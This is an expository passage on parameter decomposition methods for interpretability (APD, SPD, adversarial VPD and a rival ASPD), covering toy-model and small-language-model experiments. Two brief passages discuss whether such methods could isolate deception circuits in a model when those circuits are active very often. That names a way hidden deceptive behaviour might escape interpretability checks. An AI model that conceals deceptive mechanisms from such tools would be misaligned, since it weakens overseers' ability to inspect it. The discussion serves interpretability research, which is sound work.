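Filan tested the objective with several hypothetical decompositions. In one, each layer of the network is a component. The layers add up to the whole network, and it seemed to him that no other arrangement could have a lower total rank.

Sharkey replied that using one component per layer would be the best decomposition only if every input used every neuron, in which case the network would do the same thing to all inputs and one linear transformation could replace it. Useful networks treat different inputs differently. For example, a network with three layers of rank 100 might consist of two separate networks, each handling half of the inputs. With one component per layer, every input uses three components with a total rank of 300. Splitting each layer in two gives six components, but each input still uses only three, with a total rank of 150. Filan accepted this answer,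 which depends on counting rank separately for each input.

Filan was harder to convince that different inputs would share components. Suppose one input uses components 1, 3 and 5 and another uses 2, 4 and 6, even though the network does much the same thing with both. Three components would be enough for the two inputs, but the minimality loss counts only how many each input uses. Sharkey first said that averaging over many inputs would favour shared components. Filan couldn't see how, since training would strengthen 1, 3 and 5 on the first input and 2, 4 and 6 on the second.

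They settled instead on the explanation that if both inputs use the same part of the network, training pulls both sets of components toward that part until they merge. The faithfulness loss also favors merging, though neither of them mentioned it at this point. If components 1 and 2 were both full copies of the same mechanism, the sum of the components would contain it twice, but the original weights contain it only once. Halving the strength of each copy would fix the sum, but then neither could reproduce the output alone.

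As Filan pointed out, their explanation assumes that the network has a true decomposition for training to approach. Sharkey was undecided about this. He thought that even in a toy model, where the designer knows the intended mechanisms, the intended explanation might just be the shortest of several equivalent ones. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues also leave the question open in their work on language models, noting that one must first accept philosophically that larger networks have such mechanisms. If they don't, APD may still provide a useful description, but it would be harder to say what makes one decomposition correct.

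#### The steering wheel and the speedometer

Filan then imagined applying APD to a car. The steering wheel and the speedometer are both in use whenever the car is, so he worried that APD would treat them as one mechanism. Merging them adds no complexity and leaves one component instead of two.

Sharkey answered that it depends on what the car is supposed to do. Removing the speedometer changes nothing for a driver who ignores it and only wants to get from A to B. He preferred the example of the engine and the brakes, which APD can tell apart because drivers don't brake all the time. But in giving that reason he conceded Filan's point about parts that are always in use together. Filan concluded that APD needs varied inputs, such as a mechanic's test that uses the speedometer without the steering wheel, and Sharkey agreed.

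Sharkey thought that in networks trained on the multiplication tables of mathematical groups, all the mechanisms might be active all the time, so APD would return the original network undivided. He was willing to accept that. The problem could matter more in a language model. In the comments on the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader worried that circuits behind dangerous deception might be active very often. An author replied that the new method could find components that are active on many words, but would have trouble separating circuits in the same layer that are all active on every word of every prompt. Even in theory, it couldn't separate two circuits that the model always used together.

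Sharkey thought some dependence on the inputs was unavoidable, because what a network does depends on what it receives. He hoped that a good method would give the same components for any large enough sample of the training data, though he expected it to fail on sufficiently adversarial samples. This dependence on inputs weakens one of his main arguments for studying weights, that they should support more robust claims about new situations. Although the weights stay the same in a new situation, how APD divides them depends on the inputs it was run on.

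#### The unused brakes

In Filan's last case, a driver isn't braking. A gradient measures the effect of a small change, and pressing the brake pedal slightly would slow the car, so he thought a gradient-based test would always count the brakes as active.

Sharkey said the gradient is supposed to estimate what would happen if the brakes were gone. The attribution formula supports this, because it multiplies the gradient by the component itself and so considers only changes that strengthen or weaken that component. If a driver isn't using the brakes, weakening them slightly has no effect.

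A gradient can still give a bad estimate of what happens when a component is removed completely. For example, attention layers use a function called softmax to turn scores into shares of attention. If two positions in a text have scores of 10 and 0, the first receives 99.995% of the attention. The gradient predicts that lowering the first score to 0 would reduce this share by about 0.05 percentage points, but it would actually fall to 50%. APD could therefore overlook a mechanism because the network relies on it so heavily.

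It was unclear how often this happens in practice. In the comments on Apollo Research's post, one of the authors said that removing components one at a time had given much the same attributions in early experiments, mostly on one small hand-built network. A reader had found close agreement in larger models too. But the authors expected to need a better method for larger networks or other architectures.

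### Is it just a sparse autoencoder for weights?

Filan compares APD to a sparse autoencoder, and the comparison fits much of the procedure. Both methods search for short descriptions, and APD's selection of the top k components resembles the training of TopK autoencoders. Shai's objection about "activation decomposition" is similar.

The best answer to both is a case that Braun and colleagues describe, in which a layer multiplies its input by a matrix M. A transcoder can split this operation into any number of latents. Suppose the inputs are points in a plane and the transcoder has latents for eight evenly spaced directions. If it can use only one latent at a time, its approximation of the input, before multiplication by M, can be off by up to 38% of the input's length. With 100 directions, the largest error is about 3%. More latents always give a better approximation, even though the layer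 performs only one operation.

APD can't do the same, because its components must add up to M. A component that reproduced M's output for inputs along just one of the 100 directions would be a rank-one piece of M, but the 100 pieces would add up to 50 times M. Dividing each piece by 50 would correct the sum, but then a single piece would produce only a fiftieth of the right output. The best solution is therefore one component that contains all of M.

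This distinguishes APD from activation-based methods, whose dictionaries don't have to add up to anything fixed. Shai is right that the word "mechanism" would fit either approach, so the case for APD rests more on this constraint than on its vocabulary. The constraint requires the assumption that a network's mechanisms combine by addition in its weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. This held approximately in their toy models, but they considered it an open empirical question for other networks.

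The argument also concerns the best possible solution, which training may not find. Filan had worried that the toy experiments were more about representations than mechanisms. Sharkey shared the concern and suggested putting a rotation or an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, in the middle of the toy model of superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested the version with an identity matrix. Its new method, SPD, could use up to 20 rank-one pieces for each matrix but needed only five for W and two for the identity matrix, the fewest possible for a matrix of rank two. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in this model, so the experiment supports the linear-map argument but does not show that APD can take advantage of it.

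### Features, and the parts Sharkey would replace

The middle matrix in that experiment is a mechanism, but it doesn't correspond to any one property of the input, because it is active on nearly every input. In his June 2025 post, Sharkey accordingly treats mechanisms as more fundamental than features, which he defines as "properties of the input that activate particular mechanisms". A network has a "cat" feature, for example, if one of its mechanisms becomes active when the input contains a cat.

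This definition avoids the problems with the older ones. For example, "cat or car" counts as a feature only if the network has specific machinery for that combination. The definition should also cover multidimensional features such as the circle of weekdays, because a mechanism can have a rank above one, although Braun and colleagues left that for future work. But it is only as precise as the decomposition, since a different α or set of inputs could merge two mechanisms, which would change the network's features.

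Sharkey regarded much of APD as a first attempt. He wanted to replace the gradient-based attributions and avoid choosing k in advance. Filan had expected the minimum description length principle to determine k, but Sharkey thought it could at best identify the good trade-offs between accuracy, simplicity and the number of active components. He was also open to replacing the measure of simplicity, which adds up ranks layer by layer and so can penalise a computation merely for being spread over two layers.

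Sharkey considered it fundamental to split the weights into directions in parameter space. He thought that making these directions add up to the original weights was probably a powerful way to do this, but not necessarily the only one. Any alternative would need another way to prevent a linear map from being split endlessly.

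## How far has parameter decomposition been made to work?

The pentagon model that APD decomposed has a weight matrix of only ten numbers. Braun and colleagues also tried APD on a network with 100 inputs and a hidden layer of 50 neurons. For each input x, the network had to output x + ReLU(x). Its errors were smaller than they would have been if it had used one neuron per function and computed only 50 of the 100. It seemed to compute all 100 functions by spreading each one over several neurons, which the team called compressed computation.

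APD found a component for each input. To test them, the team activated one input at a time and switched off half of the components. The output stayed close to the original as long as the component for the active input was still on. In another version, with the 50 neurons divided between two layers, APD found components that spanned both, but it separated the functions less cleanly.

The network was probably not doing what its designers thought. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues, 2025) traced its advantage to an unintended feature of the set-up. (Stefan Heimersheim worked on both this paper and APD.) The network represents its 100 inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Any two directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so a little of each input leaks into the others. The hidden layer can reduce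 the error by correcting this leakage, without computing any extra functions. The advantage grew with the amount of leakage and vanished when there was none. APD may still have described the network correctly, but the experiment is no longer evidence that APD can separate more functions than there are neurons.

This adds to Filan and Sharkey's shared worry about whether the toy experiments were really about mechanisms. APD also needed too many parameters to be practical for larger models. Because each component is as large as the whole network, splitting a model with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would take 280 billion numbers. APD was also sensitive to its settings, which is an obstacle because the best value of k is usually unknown in a real model.

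### Random ablations instead of gradients

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) to deal with the heavy computation and the fragility. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents. Each subcomponent can be stored as a read direction and a write direction, so one from a 768 by 3,072 matrix takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into full components afterwards.

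SPD also replaces APD's gradients and its choice of the top k components. For every subcomponent, a small extra network predicts a causal importance, g, between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always runs at full strength. One with g = 0 can have any strength from zero to full, and one with g = 0.95 loses at most 5%. Training penalises any change in the network's output, which pushes g up for subcomponents that the network needs. A separate penalty pushes all the values of g down. SPD therefore tests directly whether the network can do without a subcomponent, where APD relied on a gradient to estimate it.

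In the toy models of superposition, SPD's subcomponents pointed in the right directions and had almost exactly the right lengths, whereas APD's were too short. SPD doesn't penalise the size of the weights, so it doesn't push them to shrink.

The results were less clear for the compressed-computation network. Both SPD and APD found 100 parts in the matrix leading into the neurons, one per input. But APD also split the matrix leading out of them into about 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and APD went wrong because k was badly chosen. But they admit that they didn't know the true answer beforehand, and when they set SPD's penalty on importance too high, it split the matrix in much the same way as APD.

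SPD also worked on a three-layer version of the network, with 102 functions and 51 neurons, whereas APD had worked poorly on networks deeper than two layers. Results for the two- and three-layer networks still varied with the random starting point.

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied SPD to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. One test used a two-layer network that had to detect the second appearance of a marker token and output the token that had followed the first. This requires carrying information from the marker to the next token, then from there to the marker's second appearance. SPD identified the attention heads that work this way, which are called induction heads. The other test applied SPD to part of GPT-2 Small, using short factual sentences such as one about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so few examples, training can use the many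 idle subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit instead of revealing the original one.

### Why the ablations became adversarial

When Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on language models, they found that random ablations missed serious faults. Suppose 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change an output by 0.01, half upwards and half downwards. With all of them on, the changes cancel. Random masks typically leave an error of about 0.09, but switching off only the subcomponents that push the output down changes it by 5. Random sampling would almost never find that combination.

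Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published in May 2026, searches for such combinations. It keeps SPD's random masks and adds masks that an optimiser adjusts to do as much damage as possible within the limits set by the causal importances. The subcomponents and importances must then change so that even these masks do little damage.

Letting the adversary choose masks freely would make the test too strict. The small changes in the example could be harmless interference between circuits that share neurons, and an adversary could add them up into a large error on one particular input. For evaluation, the team therefore makes the adversary use the same masks for every passage in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs.

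VPD also penalises subcomponents that are active very often. Without this penalty, a rank-one subcomponent can serve two unrelated computations, one when the input points along its read direction and the other when the input points the opposite way.

### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained themselves. They decomposed the 28 million weights outside the model's input and output vocabulary tables into up to 38,912 subcomponents, which together contain about 120 million numbers. The same number of APD components would have contained about a trillion. However, the network that predicts causal importance was now a transformer, with layers 2,048 numbers wide, compared with 768 in the model being decomposed.

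Only 9,972 subcomponents had an average importance above one in a million, and the model needed about 205 of them at each position in a text. Many have a recognisable role. One is active on conjunctions such as "and" and "but", another on the word "it". To test how consistent these roles are, the team asked a language model to find the one passage that didn't belong in a set where the others all activated the same subcomponent. VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, provided the team ignored importances below 0.1.

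The clearest advance is in attention, which Sharkey had found awkward to decompose with sparse dictionaries. How much one position attends to another depends on a query computed at the first and a key computed at the second. VPD found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weights in several heads, that together direct attention to the most recent tokens. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the interaction between them, attention to recent tokens collapsed in every head that had shown much of it. Other pairs have narrower functions. One links verbs such as "is" to an earlier "it", though it often links them to an "it" from an unrelated sentence.

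The query and key for recent tokens are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. One author cited this example in reply to the forum reader who worried about frequently used deception circuits. The reader thought such circuits might be rare when a model is first trained on ordinary text but become much more common in later training. The example shows that VPD can find one mechanism that is almost always active, but not that it can separate several such mechanisms from each other.

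#### Does the answer depend on the number of subcomponents?

VPD was meant to avoid feature splitting. To test this, the team ran it with half, one, two and four times the original number of available subcomponents. This time they counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once in a million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents and roughly the same accuracy. By contrast, transcoders given larger dictionaries used nearly all of the extra latents.

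Although the number of subcomponents is steady, the subcomponents themselves vary between runs. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD from different random starting points, the write directions in one run had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48 to their closest matches in another. For transcoders trained in the usual way, the figure was 0.81. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, did no better than VPD, so the training objective may be part of the reason. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to find its one true set of mechanisms.

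### How much of the model does it capture?

The subcomponents reproduce the model well when they are all on, but much less well when only the important ones are on. The table gives the next-token prediction error and the share of training compute recovered, a measure that OpenAI applied to GPT-4. The original model's prediction error is 2.71.

| Subcomponents in use | Prediction error | Compute recovered |
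|---|---|---|
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones turned down at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Bushnaq and colleagues compare these figures favourably with the 10% for OpenAI's sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, because that autoencoder replaced the activations at only one layer, whereas VPD decomposes nearly the whole model. But the models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute with similar efficiency. The measure is also very sensitive, since an increase of 0.01 in the error is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of the training compute. Even so, an explanation that uses only the important subcomponents leaves out a good deal of what the model has learned.

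Adversarial masks do far more damage. The team measured it by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence was 0.83. If the original model had been certain of the next word, this would mean the masked model gave that word a probability of 44%. After 160 steps the divergence was 25, which would mean a probability of less than one in ten billion. The model therefore needs some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents. The researchers don't want complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they expected more than this to be possible. They also have no satisfactory way to decide how much robustness is enough.

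That matters because this robustness is supposed to rule out fake decompositions. It would also allow researchers to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

#### The comparison with transcoders

The team replaced the model's four MLP layers (the layers of neurons between its attention layers) with transcoders and compared the results with VPD's. VPD gave more accurate predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way, one layer at a time, when both used the same number of active parts. This held for three ways of counting the parts.

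But VPD learns from the model's final output, which gives it an advantage when that output is tested. When the team trained transcoders on the same objective, VPD's lead disappeared. In one comparison, the transcoders increased the prediction error by 0.23, while VPD increased it by 0.42.

Those transcoders did well only under the conditions they were trained in. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations at every layer increased the prediction error by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received activations containing earlier transcoders' errors. Those trained on activations with errors did badly on activations without them. This suggests that the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for one another's mistakes, which makes them a poor guide to what each original layer does. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 throughout, so its advantage is more in consistency than in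 accuracy.

### Tracing and editing a computation

The adversarial masks also changed what the team found when they traced single predictions. Given "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The team looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that could produce this prediction. Six were enough when all the others were simply switched off, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. Four of the six carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two respond to the verb by making a pronoun more likely.

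Six subcomponents are enough to produce the word "her", but they don't suppress the computations that favour other words, and adversarial masks on the remaining subcomponents reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. When the team required the set to withstand such masks, it grew to 150 subcomponents, and even then the probability fell to 0.443. Researchers often look for circuits by finding a small set of parts that can reproduce a behaviour on their own, so this result is a warning for much of the field. The team did not try to understand all 150 subcomponents, which is also discouraging for anyone who hoped that explanations would be short.

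To test whether they could use the decomposition to change the model, the team edited one subcomponent by hand. It was active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction so that the model would predict "o" next and turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text.

The team compared the manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. A LoRA trained on ten examples had fewer side effects on nearby text than the manual edit, but more on text in general. One trained on 947 examples did better on both. The team calls its example "cherry picked" because the model happened to have a few subcomponents devoted almost entirely to emoticons. The edit shows that a person can work out what a subcomponent does and deliberately change it, but it does not yet show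 that this is the best way to edit a model.

### A test on larger models

An outside test published in September 2026 gives reason to doubt the VPD team's view that their approach was more or less ready for models that people care about. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) compared VPD with their own method, ASPD, on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B. ASPD ties each piece of the matrix to a latent in a sparse dictionary, and the piece is active only when its latent is. It also learns from the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

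A language model again had to find the odd one out among examples. On the Gemma matrix, it succeeded 62% of the time for ASPD and 20% for VPD, which is the rate expected from guessing. VPD's pieces also tended to be active on the same tokens as one another, with an average overlap of 0.44, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. VPD improved when Cao and colleagues added their training signal, but it still did worse than ASPD.

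VPD could have scored no better than chance because this particular run failed. The method needs careful tuning for each new model, and the people running it were proposing a rival method. Still, difficulty with tuning was one of APD's main faults, and a method is of limited use if only its inventors can get it to work.

ASPD also drops the original requirement that the pieces add up to the model's weights. Cao and colleagues removed it by leaving out VPD's parameter and ablation losses, which had mixed or negative effects in their tests. In their framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. Requiring the pieces to add up had stopped APD from dividing a single linear operation into ever more pieces, so ASPD's better scores don't show that it would avoid feature splitting.
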